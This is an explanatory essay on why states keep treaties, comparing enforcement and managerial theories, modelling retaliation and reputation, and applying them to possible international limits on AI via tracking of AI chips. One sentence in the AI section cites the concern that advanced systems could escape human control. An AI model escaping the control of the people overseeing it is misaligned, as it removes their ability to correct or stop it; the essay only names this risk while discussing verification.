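# How interdependence and precise rules hold states to treaties, and whether they could hold states to limits on AI

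## What counts as keeping a treaty, and what counts as enforcing one?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States use treaties to fix tariffs, limit weapons, manage fish stocks and run air traffic, and they make far more of them than they once did. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites a count of 10,189 treaties and other international agreements that the United States made between 1789 and 1979, 8,955 of them from 1933 or later. States build institutions, procedures and habits around the more important treaties, and a treaty together with these is called a regime.

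International law binds a state only with its own consent, and there is no world police force to arrest a government that breaks its word. Yet most governments seem to keep most of their promises. The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly all nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time", a line other scholars have often repeated. One explanation is that states depend on one another and would lose by a breach. Another is that exact rules make a breach too plain to deny. Both explanations bear on the newer question of whether states could hold one another to limits on artificial intelligence (AI). People who disagree about whether treaties work often mean different things by "keep" and "enforce", so both words need defining first.

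### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason for it. For example, a country that emits 100 units of a pollutant a year might sign a treaty that caps its emissions at 90. Its power companies are already swapping coal for gas, and without the treaty its emissions would still fall to 80 within ten years. If it emits 80 ten years later, it has complied in full, even though the treaty did nothing to reduce its emissions.

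Suppose instead that the treaty had set the cap at 50, and the country had tried hard and cut its emissions to 60. It is in breach, but it emits 20 units less than it otherwise would have.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The paper measures depth by what the treaty requires, not by what states go on to do. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the treaty itself causes. If *b* is the country's emissions without the treaty, *c* is the cap and *a* is its actual emissions, then the country complies when *a* is no greater than *c*. The treaty's depth is *b* − *c* (or zero, if the cap is above *b*), and its effectiveness is *b* − *a*. So the cap of 90 has no depth and no effect, while the cap of 50 has a depth of 30 and an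 effect of 20. Compliance is the easiest of the three to measure because it doesn't depend on *b*, but for the same reason it is the least informative about the treaty.

States can comply with a treaty that has done little or nothing to change their behavior. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, as Raustiala (2000) recounts in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. Compliance appeared nearly perfect, though whalers hardly changed what they did and later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data. When the Soviet economy collapsed, pollution fell with it, and the successor states were in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties that they had done nothing to carry out.

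Speed limits are the opposite case. Most drivers exceed them, yet they slow traffic down. Raustiala points to Montana, which in the 1990s had no numerical limit for daytime driving and asked only that drivers keep to a reasonable speed. In the first months, the share of drivers going above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5%. Most of the fast drivers came from out of state, perhaps attracted by the new rule, so the increase probably overstates the old limit's effect on local drivers. It still suggests that the old limit had slowed some drivers, even though most broke it.

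In Montana, researchers were lucky enough to see the same roads with and without the rule. Nobody can observe *b* for most treaties, so every figure for their depth or effectiveness depends partly on a guess. Downs and colleagues suggest using the state of affairs at signing or extending the trend of earlier years, and they admit that both estimates are crude. The START agreement on strategic nuclear weapons shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. Those cuts look deep compared with what the Soviet Union had done during the Cold War, but the Soviet political system was gone, and nobody knows what its successor would have done without a treaty.

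Compliance is also hard to count. Chayes and Chayes ask how Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should weigh against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They knew of nobody who had supplied evidence for Henkin's claim that almost all nations meet almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time, and they treat it as a useful working assumption.

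### Two meanings of "without enforcement"

Chayes and Chayes belong to the managerial school, which blames most treaty breaches on ambiguity, incapacity or delay, and would rather clarify the rules and help states comply than punish them. The enforcement school holds that treaties demanding real change need a credible threat of punishment. Much of their disagreement is about what it means for a treaty to hold "without enforcement".

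The phrase can mean that no central body has the power to punish violations, which is true of most treaties and rarely disputed. It can also mean that nobody punishes violations at all, so a state could break the treaty and suffer nothing for it. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does not support it.

Both ideas appear within a few pages of each other in *On Compliance*. Chayes and Chayes write that military and economic sanctions are "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy", so states seldom use them. They also discuss the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against each other's missiles. They argue that without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have drawn a limited response, perhaps a matching American system. Building the same system in breach of the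 treaty would have set off "a hostile reaction across the board" and put cooperation at risk for a long time. They offer this as evidence that states take legal obligation seriously. A member of the enforcement school would see the same reaction as a heavy punishment.

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, thought that this difference in what people count accounted for much of the tension between international lawyers and political economists. Lawyers tend to look for the penalties that the agreement lays down, the remedies in the general law of treaties, and public disgrace. Political economists count anything that offsets what a state could gain by cheating:

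- sanctions that one or more states organise for the occasion
- a promised loan or transfer of technology that never arrives
- exclusion from some other joint venture
- a matching breach of the same treaty.

In their view, enforcement is a strategy for creating expectations, and responding to a violation is only one part of it. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. The record would therefore show no sanctions whether threats were irrelevant or completely successful.

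Punishment also doesn't need a central authority, and Downs and colleagues give several examples. In the Kissinger years, Washington and Moscow linked one area of their dealings to another. American statutes have let the United States act alone to enforce fishery and wildlife agreements. In the European Union, domestic law provides some of the enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that such decentralised arrangements are the most effective available, and they think most of their opponents in the managerial school would agree.

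Under the broad definition, which counts lost goodwill and a damaged reputation as punishment, almost any kept promise can look like the product of enforcement, and the theory becomes very hard to refute. Chayes and Chayes make a similar complaint about realists, who explain what states do by power and interest. They argue that adding reputation to the calculation takes away much of the realist theory's force. A workable compromise is to call something enforcement when a central body or the other parties penalize a state because it broke a rule. This includes a tariff that a trading partner raises in answer to a breach, and the hostile reaction that would have followed a breach of the ABM Treaty, but not a recession that cuts a country's exports.

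Some agreements need no enforcement even in this wide sense. Downs mentions rules for bank transfers between countries, for emergencies at sea and for giving notice of nuclear accidents. A state may have preferred different rules, but once the others have settled on these, it gains nothing by departing from them. Tariff cuts do need enforcement, because each state would do best if it kept its own barriers up while everyone else lowered theirs, and enforcement has to take that gain away.

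An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it because of how the others would respond to a breach, with no central enforcer. The name is a little misleading, since the parties themselves do the enforcing. According to Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, those who draft a treaty can rely on self-enforcement or have a third party enforce it by coercion, much as the parties to a private contract can. They caution that studies of private contracts offer some evidence that coercive sanctions crowd out self-enforcement.

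### Finding a breach and answering it

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule, then judging that it has complied, that it has not, or that the evidence is unclear. Penalizing a breach is a separate task, and often a separate body has to do it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes its model of this division from nuclear non-proliferation. There, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check compliance, and the agency refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through a report to the United Nations Security Council. Governments then decide on any punishment.

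A state can fail to detect treaty violations, or it can detect them and fail to respond. Both problems arose under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of the main naval powers. According to the historical work that Downs and colleagues draw on, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to the ones it knew about or suspected. Better verification could have solved only the first problem.

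Scholars disagree about whether discovery deters cheating by itself. In another work, Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery lowers the expected benefit of cheating, and so deters a violator whether or not sanctions are likely. Downs and colleagues reply that transparency nearly always matters because of the reaction it provokes. Chayes and Chayes have a fair point where a breach benefits the violator only while it stays secret. For example, a hidden weapons programme loses much of its value once a rival knows of it and starts its own. But the rival's response is what removes the gain, so the example supports Downs and colleagues at least as much.

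### Interdependence and precision

Two states are interdependent when each would be harmed if its dealings with the other were cut off. This is true of countries that trade heavily and could not easily replace each other as customers or suppliers, but not of countries that exchange only a few luxuries, even if they are friendly. Each interdependent state has something to lose by breaking a treaty and something to withhold if the other cheats.

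A rule is more precise the less room it leaves for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. The Washington Naval Treaty had both precise and vague rules. It let states convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, so Downs and colleagues could compare that limit with the USS *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which were each closer to 36,000 tons. It also restricted fortifications in the Pacific but didn't define "naval base" or "fortification", which left room to argue about what the restriction covered.

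### Why states discuss limits on AI, and the hardware involved

The case for an agreement on AI starts from dangers that cross borders. Baker and colleagues expect advanced systems to bring benefits in medicine, education and research, but warn that they could also escape human control or make weapons of mass destruction easier to build. A state that takes care with its own systems is still exposed to the dangers of everyone else's, and its caution may weaken its AI industry. This gives each government a reason to prefer joint limits to holding back alone. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be retreating from more ambitious proposals for fear of falling behind the other country. The main reason to think rival powers might agree on AI is that they have made agreements over shared dangers before, most notably on nuclear weapons.

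Much of the discussion about limiting AI focuses on computing hardware, because AI chips are easier to track than software, data or electricity. Software and data take up very little physical space, and electricity has too many other uses for anyone to learn much from a power bill. An AI chip is a processor that can do many simple arithmetic operations at the same time. Companies link thousands of these chips into a cluster and house one or more clusters in a data centre, a building with the power supply and cooling the machines need.

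A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or develops it further. Deployment is running the finished model for users, and it can use the same chips. Baker and colleagues call development or deployment large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They noted in early 2025 that the most advanced projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips.

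The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and a run's total includes every operation from start to finish. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. The H100, a chip the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in AI training. Chips in real use fall well short of their top speed. If 5,000 H100s ran at 40% of theirs for 100 days, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

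Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion depends on the measure of speed, since a newer chip may be much faster than the H100 in one number format but only somewhat faster in another. A treaty that counted hardware in this unit would have to specify which measure it used.

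## Do states keep treaties because the treaties work?

A good record of compliance could mean that treaties change what states do, or that states only promise what they would have done anyway. The managerial school leans towards the first explanation and the enforcement school towards the second. Decades of research have only partly settled the question.

### Why governments might comply without threats

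Chayes and Chayes expect governments to keep most of their treaties because of efficiency, interests and norms. On efficiency, they argue that decisions take time and money, so a ministry follows a treaty rule until something important changes instead of constantly reassessing whether the rule is still worth following. Officials who dislike the treaty tend to argue about what it means, because it would be hard to persuade others to break it outright.

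Interests matter because a state need not sign a treaty that doesn't suit it. Negotiation also gives governments time to work out what they want. Before the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the US State Department cleared its position with the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. After this process, most of the officials who could obstruct a treaty have had a chance to object. The process can still fail, as it did when a new American administration found the Law of the Sea convention unacceptable after more than ten years of negotiation.

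The argument from norms is that governments feel bound by law, much as people do. Chayes and Chayes think the best evidence is the care that states take in making treaties, which would make little sense if nobody expected to be bound by them. But this care would make just as much sense if governments feared retaliation for a breach.

Deliberate breaches seem uncommon. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign policy. He found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and there was a serious question of whether to honour it. Either school could cite this number as support, since a treaty that requires very little seldom becomes inconvenient.

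Chayes and Chayes think most breaches come from ambiguity, incapacity or delay rather than defiance. Incapacity is a particular problem when a treaty regulates private conduct. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change what power stations and drivers do. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its members to report how much of these chemicals they consumed. Four years later, only about half had fully complied. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the figures without technical help. Rich countries have similar problems. Suppliers in the United States and West Germany sold to Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, though their governments presumably had as much will and ability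 to control such exports as any.

The ozone treaties also show that findings about compliance depend on when it is assessed. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol called for a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by that year. An assessment in 1986 would have found full compliance, but at that point the regime required almost nothing of states.

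Besides clearer rules and practical help, Chayes and Chayes emphasize persuasion. A government accused of a breach has to explain itself, and as others examine its excuses, it may eventually have to choose between obeying the rule and openly defying it.

Abram and Antonia Chayes have little faith in sanctions. Their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, argues that treaties rarely authorize sanctions, that states rarely impose them even when authorized, and that they rarely work when imposed. Sanctions also look illegitimate, because only major powers can impose them alone and they work best against weak countries. Ronald Mitchell, another member of the managerial school, adds that responding to a violation by breaking the treaty in turn may hurt the members that kept it while barely hurting the violator.

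Yet some of the successes in *On Compliance* involved threats. In 1989 the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species banned the ivory trade. Japan, a major importer, had a legal right to opt out. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and there was open talk of rejecting Japan's offer to host the next conference. Japan accepted the ban. It also joined a moratorium on whaling after years of appeals had failed and the United States threatened trade sanctions. Chayes and Chayes report all of this, and they accept coercion in egregious cases. The ivory threats weren't strictly enforcement, because opting out would have broken no rule, but they added considerable pressure to the attempts at persuasion.

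### Shallow treaties and deep ones

Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties and rarely punish one another for breaches, but they object to the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

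States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break. If they comply well without enforcement, that might be because they would keep any treaty, or because they avoid the treaties that would need enforcing.

Downs and colleagues argue that the deeper a treaty is, the more a state can gain by cheating and the larger the threat needed to stop it. In their model of a tariff agreement between two countries, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut much above 37%. The general relationship holds wherever each side would do best by cheating while the other complies, though the numbers depend on the model's assumptions.

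They think the Montreal Protocol was shallower than it looks. Most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it, and they cite two economists, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it codified reductions polluters were ready to make voluntarily. Downs adds that the main American producers had developed substitutes, so companies such as DuPont had a reason to lobby for a ban. This is good evidence that the early cuts cost companies little, but it doesn't show that the treaty did nothing. Companies that expect a ban may act before it takes effect, and the early cuts are weak evidence about the complete phase-out the parties agreed to in 1990.

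Fishing treaties were more ambitious. Eleven international commissions issued weakly enforced rules, which states often broke. Monitoring catches is expensive, so a lack of capacity explains some of the violations, but many of the main offenders were developed countries that could have paid for it. The larger problem was that no government wanted to restrain its own fleet while others ignored the rules. In trade and European integration, by contrast, states strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments.

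Both schools cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the parties instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with oil. Compliance rose to almost 100%, even though the tanks were costly. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port authorities could easily check for a tank but nobody could watch every captain at sea. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because detection and punishment improved together, the case can't show how well either would have worked alone. It does suggest that a rule that is easy to check can make punishment simple and reliable.

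Downs also doubts that ambiguity and incapacity are as innocent as they look. Negotiators sometimes write a vague clause because they couldn't agree on a clear one, and a state that wants to cheat can claim to have misunderstood. A government also partly chooses how much money and attention to give a treaty. If states that breach a treaty get aid, other governments may decide that compliance isn't urgent. The half-finished ozone reports still don't look like cheating. But if ambiguity were usually accidental, states would be eager to clear it up once someone noticed it, and Downs expects that they will often resist.

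### Do deeper treaties have stronger enforcement?

Each side may have picked the cases above because they suited its argument. Downs and two colleagues tried to avoid this problem by examining all fifty multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration. Five used language too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action". The other ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. This supports the Chayeses' claim that treaties rarely grant a power to punish, at least in environmental policy.

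The researchers then gave each agreement one score for enforcement and another for depth. To score depth, they used published descriptions of the agreement's effects to estimate how much members' behaviour had changed since it was signed. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one), which was statistically significant at the 0.01 level.

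That relationship is strong but hard to interpret. These depth scores measure the change that took place, whatever caused it, rather than the change a treaty requires. If a recession closed factories soon after states signed an agreement, the agreement would look deep. The correlation could arise because states attach penalties to demanding treaties, or because penalties make treaties work. It could also arise because states that care about a problem tend both to write strict rules and to change their behaviour, which would be consistent with the managerial view. Thirty-five of the fifty agreements have little or no enforcement, so the result depends heavily on the other fifteen.

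Downs takes the correlation mainly as evidence that states believe deep commitments need enforcement and won't accept them without it. He concedes that this belief could be mistaken. A clean test would compare deep treaties that differ only in their penalties, but few such pairs exist because states usually add penalties to deep treaties. He calls his data only a small first step.

Some scholars go further than Chayes and Chayes and argue that strong enforcement does harm, because it deters states that might have joined a softer treaty and gradually come to support its aims. Downs and his colleagues looked for this effect in the same fifty agreements. Fourteen had started with broad membership, soft commitments, near-unanimous voting and no coercive enforcement. Seven had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other states later. The typical strict agreement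 achieved significantly more cooperation, even after allowing for its size, and nearly a third of the soft ones appeared to achieve nothing. Membership of the strict agreements also grew by an average of 308%. Seven is a small sample, and a group that starts with few members can easily grow by a large percentage, but strong enforcement evidently didn't stop these agreements from growing.

### Does a treaty change its members or only select them?

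Even if a treaty is demanding, its members may behave better than other states because states that already behaved better chose to join. The best-known dispute about this concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. It also promises not to run multiple exchange rates without permission, though it may still control capital movements. Members could delay accepting these obligations, so researchers can compare those that had accepted with those that hadn't.

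Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied which governments made this commitment and how well they kept it, and concluded that the commitment itself restrained them. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that comparing states that signed with states that didn't is misleading unless it accounts for everything that leads states to sign, including factors researchers can't observe.

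An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose 40 countries have strong finances and 60 have weak ones. In any year, 10% of the strong countries and 60% of the weak ones restrict payments, and signing makes no difference to either group. If 36 strong countries and 6 weak ones sign, about 17% of the signatories will restrict payments in a typical year, compared with about 57% of the rest. The treaty seems to cut the rate of restrictions by about 40 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from which countries signed.

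If researchers know which countries have strong finances, they can fix this by comparing strong signatories with strong non-signatories, and weak with weak. The apparent effect then disappears. This method, called matching, pairs states that are alike in every recorded way. It can't correct for differences nobody recorded, such as how determined a finance minister was to keep the currency open. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that tries to correct for unobserved differences as well, and concluded that the treaty mostly selected states that would have complied anyway.

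Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, rejected both the argument and the method. They pointed out that a treaty can both select its members and restrain them, so evidence of selection doesn't count against restraint. They also argued that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors were distributed, and that it was statistically inconsistent, so its estimates wouldn't necessarily approach the truth even with unlimited data. They found that selection bias explained little of the difference between the two sets of results. If so, much of the disagreement came from how the researchers built their models. The data can't confirm matching's assumption that every important factor was recorded, or the assumptions von Stein's approach makes about unrecorded factors.

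A treaty can be useful even if it only selects states that would comply anyway. Simmons (2010) explains in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* that difficult steps before joining, such as winning a hard vote in the legislature, deter governments that don't mean to comply. Other states can then use membership to judge whom to trust. The prospect of losses from a breach can change what a government does after it joins. Selection may be enough for a state choosing partners, but a treaty meant to hold back an unwilling rival needs to make a breach harmful to that rival.

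One way around the selection problem is to look at cases where states had something to lose by keeping a treaty. Simmons's review describes a study by Judith Kelley of states that had joined the International Criminal Court. Between 2002 and 2006, the United States pressed governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the court, and even threatened to withdraw military aid. Such a promise conflicted with members' treaty obligations, and members with a strong commitment to the rule of law tended to refuse. In Kelley's case studies, Botswana gave in, while Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia held out and cited their existing obligations as the main reason. This is some of the best evidence for the managerial view, because the most visible threat was against states that complied. But the effect was strongest in countries that already took law seriously, so it is weak evidence about governments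 that don't.

States keep their word less reliably when their security is at stake. Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun, in a study Simmons also reviews, found that about 34% of alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Violations were more than twice as likely after a large shift in international power, a change in a member's political institutions or the formation of a new outside alliance. Benjamin Valentino and colleagues examined 148 international conflicts between 1900 and 2003 and found no sign that ratifying the laws of war reduced the intentional killing of civilians. Simmons notes that the treaties might have influenced which strategies armies chose, which the study could have missed because it treated strategy as a separate cause.

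Hoffman and colleagues tried to draw general lessons from research like this in a 2022 review in *PNAS*. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, they found that treaties have often failed to achieve their aims, except in trade and finance. The treaties that did work seemed to do so through socialisation and norms more than through long-term legal mechanisms, which supports the managerial school. But among the features negotiators can adjust, enforcement provisions were key to making treaties outside trade and finance more effective, which supports the enforcement school.

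The selection problem also affects the review. States choose which treaties to give enforcement provisions, as well as which to join, so treaties with these provisions may differ in other ways from those without them. Combining many studies reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share, so reviewers need to check whether the stronger studies have different results. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a plan for a similar review, includes separate comparisons by study design because the quality of the methods may affect the size of the effects. The exception for trade and finance is also hard to interpret. Treaties in these areas may work because states stand to lose by breaking them, or because governments that were already opening their economies signed them.

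### What each school can still claim

The managerial school is probably right about most treaties. Downs himself agrees that most agreements need little enforcement, and that joint problem-solving is often the best response when states fail to comply. Threats wouldn't have helped a ministry that couldn't count its country's ozone-destroying chemicals. Kelley's study also suggests that legal obligation itself has some influence on states, at least those with a strong rule of law.

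The managerial school can't use the average rate of compliance to predict how states would treat a much more demanding agreement, because most of that average comes from agreements that gave states little reason to cheat. The fishing commissions, whose record is poor, are a better guide to what happens when a treaty requires real sacrifices and nobody enforces it.

The enforcement school has a plausible account of why deep treaties need penalties and some evidence that states agree, but much less evidence that penalties cause the better results. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They focus on enforcement because governments have a better idea of how to use it. Nobody knows how to make a government care more about the environment, or how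 to make a weapon less attractive by changing its price.

Stronger penalties may also mean fewer members. Downs and colleagues suggest admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules, so that members can agree to stricter limits and enforce them. This would be of little use if the excluded states were the ones whose behaviour mattered most. Downs and colleagues leave open whether states must sometimes choose between a strict treaty with few members and a mild one with many.

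## How does interdependence make keeping a promise pay?

If demanding treaties need some threat behind them, that threat has to come mostly from what states can do to one another. Keohane (1984) argued in *After Hegemony* that this could work even among governments that care only about themselves, because few issues stand alone. A government that breaks one promise must deal with the same partners next year and on many other matters, so it may do better overall by keeping the promise even when breaking it looks better on the issue at hand.

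Breaking a treaty can hurt a government in four ways. The injured partner can stop keeping its side of the bargain, or it can withdraw cooperation on something else. Other states can decide that the government is a risky partner. People at home who are harmed by the breach can turn against their leaders.

### Answering a breach in kind

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both do better if both comply than if both cheat. Selfish players who meet only once will cheat, but if they expect to keep meeting, the losses from retaliation may outweigh the gain from cheating.

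Suppose two countries have agreed to keep their tariffs low, and each year is one round of the game. A country gets *T* in a round when it cheats alone, *R* when both comply and *P* when both cheat, where *T* is the largest and *P* the smallest. It values a payoff in the next round *d* times as much as the same payoff in this one, where *d* is between 0 and 1. Its partner complies until it sees a breach, and then cheats in every later round.

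Complying forever is worth *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth *T* in the first round and *P* in each later one, or *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is the extra benefit from cheating for one round before the partner responds, and the bottom is how much the cheater's payoff drops afterwards. For illustration, if *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the country complies as long as *d* is at least 0.5.

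Suppose that a breakdown would also destroy other trade between the two countries, so that *P* falls to −5. The immediate gain from cheating stays the same, but the threshold drops to 0.2, so only a very short-sighted government would cheat. This is the simplest argument that interdependence helps treaties last.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the payoffs never change, that nobody knows which round will be the last, and that the partner sees every breach, never mistakes compliance for cheating, and never cooperates again after a breach. The partner must also still be able to respond, which it might not be if the breach produced a weapon that won a war in one round. Even if all this holds, the formula shows only that compliance can last. Two countries that each expect the other to cheat still have no reason to start complying.

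Milder retaliation deters cheating only if governments are more patient. Keohane draws on the work of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who found that "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, does well in many settings. Against a partner who plays this way, a country could cheat once, accept one round of punishment and return to cooperation. If it gets 0 in the punishment round, it gains 2 and then loses 3, so *d* has to be at least two-thirds to deter it.

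A different weakness of harsh retaliation is that the cheater may not believe the partner would go through with it. After a breach, the partner gets 1 a round if it only matches the breach, and −5 if it also breaks off trade. Breaking off trade punishes the cheater far more, but it leaves the partner 6 a round worse off. The threshold of 0.2 applies only if the threat is credible. The partner would be better placed if it could withhold something that the cheater badly needs and the partner can easily do without.

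Retaliation also has to wait until somebody notices the breach. If cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds, the cheater collects *T* in each of them before falling to *P*, and the condition becomes

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the first set of payoffs, a delay of three rounds raises the smallest sufficient *d* from 0.5 to about 0.79, because 0.79 cubed is about 0.5.

| Rounds of cheating before the partner responds | Smallest *d* if *P* is 1 | Smallest *d* if *P* is −5 |
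|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Interdependence can partly make up for slow detection. If *d* is 0.9, the threat works in the first case when the partner notices within six rounds, and in the second when it notices within fifteen.

How quickly cheating is noticed depends partly on whom it hurts. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that the victims of a breach can monitor compliance at little expense, if they are able to detect the breach and willing to report it. A company that can't sell its goods abroad will soon find out why, and world trade rules rely on governments to bring complaints. A secret weapons programme may have no obvious victim until the weapon exists, so the nuclear non-proliferation regime sends its own inspectors. Victims are also of little help if their government doesn't care about them. Most human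 rights treaty bodies rarely do more than collect governments' reports on themselves, although those governments are often the ones accused.

Even a breach that everyone can see may be hard to answer in kind. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) raises this problem about the treaty that created the court. If one member shelters a war criminal, another gains nothing by sheltering one too. Reciprocity works better when members can withhold a treaty's benefits from a violator. Keohane's examples include the International Energy Agency, whose emergency oil-sharing arrangements are open only to members, and the IMF, which lends only to members. By contrast, nobody can withhold clean air from one polluting country.

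### Linking one promise to others

When responding in kind would be useless or too weak, the injured state can respond on another issue. Keohane imagines a government whose nut and bolt manufacturers want import quotas that would break the trade rules. The government might favor the quotas if nothing else were at stake. But it also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors, and it may refuse the quotas simply because breaking the rules would make that harder.

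International regimes make such links easier because they group related issues together. Most governments are organised in a similar way, so a single trade ministry handles many kinds of trade and can accept a loss on bolts for a gain on semiconductors. If the gain were in fishing rights, which another ministry handles, trade officials would probably resist, because they would lose something they cared about and get nothing in return. This suggests that threats across policy areas will be harder to organise than threats within one area, even when they would hurt the violator more.

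A state that breaks its promises also risks losing the regime itself, which is hard to build because states must overcome mutual suspicion and the difficulty of bargaining. Once a regime exists, officials get to know their counterparts and learn what other governments are likely to do. A government may therefore keep rules it dislikes because it would have nothing as good if the regime collapsed. Keohane uses this to explain why the postwar trade and monetary organisations outlived the American dominance that had helped create them.

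Linkage has a free-rider problem, though. If a violation harms thirty countries slightly, each would rather let another retaliate. Keohane thought that regimes would be weak if they relied only on specific retaliation, and noted that members had used the trade regime's retaliation provisions only once by the time he wrote.

### How far does a bad reputation travel?

Distrusting a state that breaks its promises is much easier than retaliating against it, because distrust doesn't require giving up any trade. A bad reputation also harms the violator rather than everyone, so Keohane thought reputation gave states a stronger incentive to keep their promises than the fear of setting a bad precedent did.

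The American law professor Andrew Guzman took this idea further in *How International Law Works* (2008). His theory, in Thompson's summary, rests on reciprocity, retaliation and reputation, and relies heavily on the last. Guzman thought reputation could hold together even treaties in which retaliation is useless, because many states would lower their opinion of a violator at the same time, without losing anything themselves. He compared a breach to a stone dropped in a lake, because the damage to a state's reputation spreads to other subjects but is weaker for more distant ones.

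Others doubt that the damage spreads so easily. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, observe that a state often keeps some agreements much more reliably than others, which would be odd if partners judged it by a single reputation. They compare such a state to a teenager who takes a job building a website and turns out to be a poor programmer. Neighbours who have known him for years won't let him teach their daughter programming, but will still trust him to look after the house.

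Downs and Jones argue that when a state breaks an agreement, other states learn how reliable it is in agreements that it values no more highly and whose costs change in similar ways. For example, a government might value a trade agreement at 10 and a fishing agreement at 2. If a recession adds 3 to the cost of keeping each, the government will break the fishing agreement and keep the trade agreement. Its partners should then worry about its other minor promises that become expensive in a recession, but they have learned little about its major ones. Downs and Jones conclude that reputation protects powerful states most, since losing them as partners would usually hurt other states most.

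Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, adds that a breach may make a government look more reliable in other policy areas. If voters elect a Green party, other states might expect better compliance with environmental treaties and worse compliance with trade rules that restrict environmental policy.

She also objects to treating a state as one long-lived person. A state suffers from a bad reputation for decades, but the government that decides whether to comply may be gone in two years. Short horizons weaken the threat of retaliation as much as the threat of a bad reputation. In the game, a government might normally give next year a weight of 0.9. If it has only an even chance of staying in office and doesn't care what its successors inherit, its *d* falls to 0.45. That is too low to make keeping the promise worthwhile in the first version of the game, but high enough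 in the version where trade also collapses. A dictator who fears a coup has the same problem.

A new government can also escape its predecessor's reputation. Brewster discusses how the treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay under President Bush damaged America's standing. If other states blamed his administration's views, a new president could repair most of the damage quickly. If they blamed what American voters would accept, repair would take several elections. If they blamed the powers the constitution gives any president in wartime, a single government could do little to change the country's reputation and would have less reason to try.

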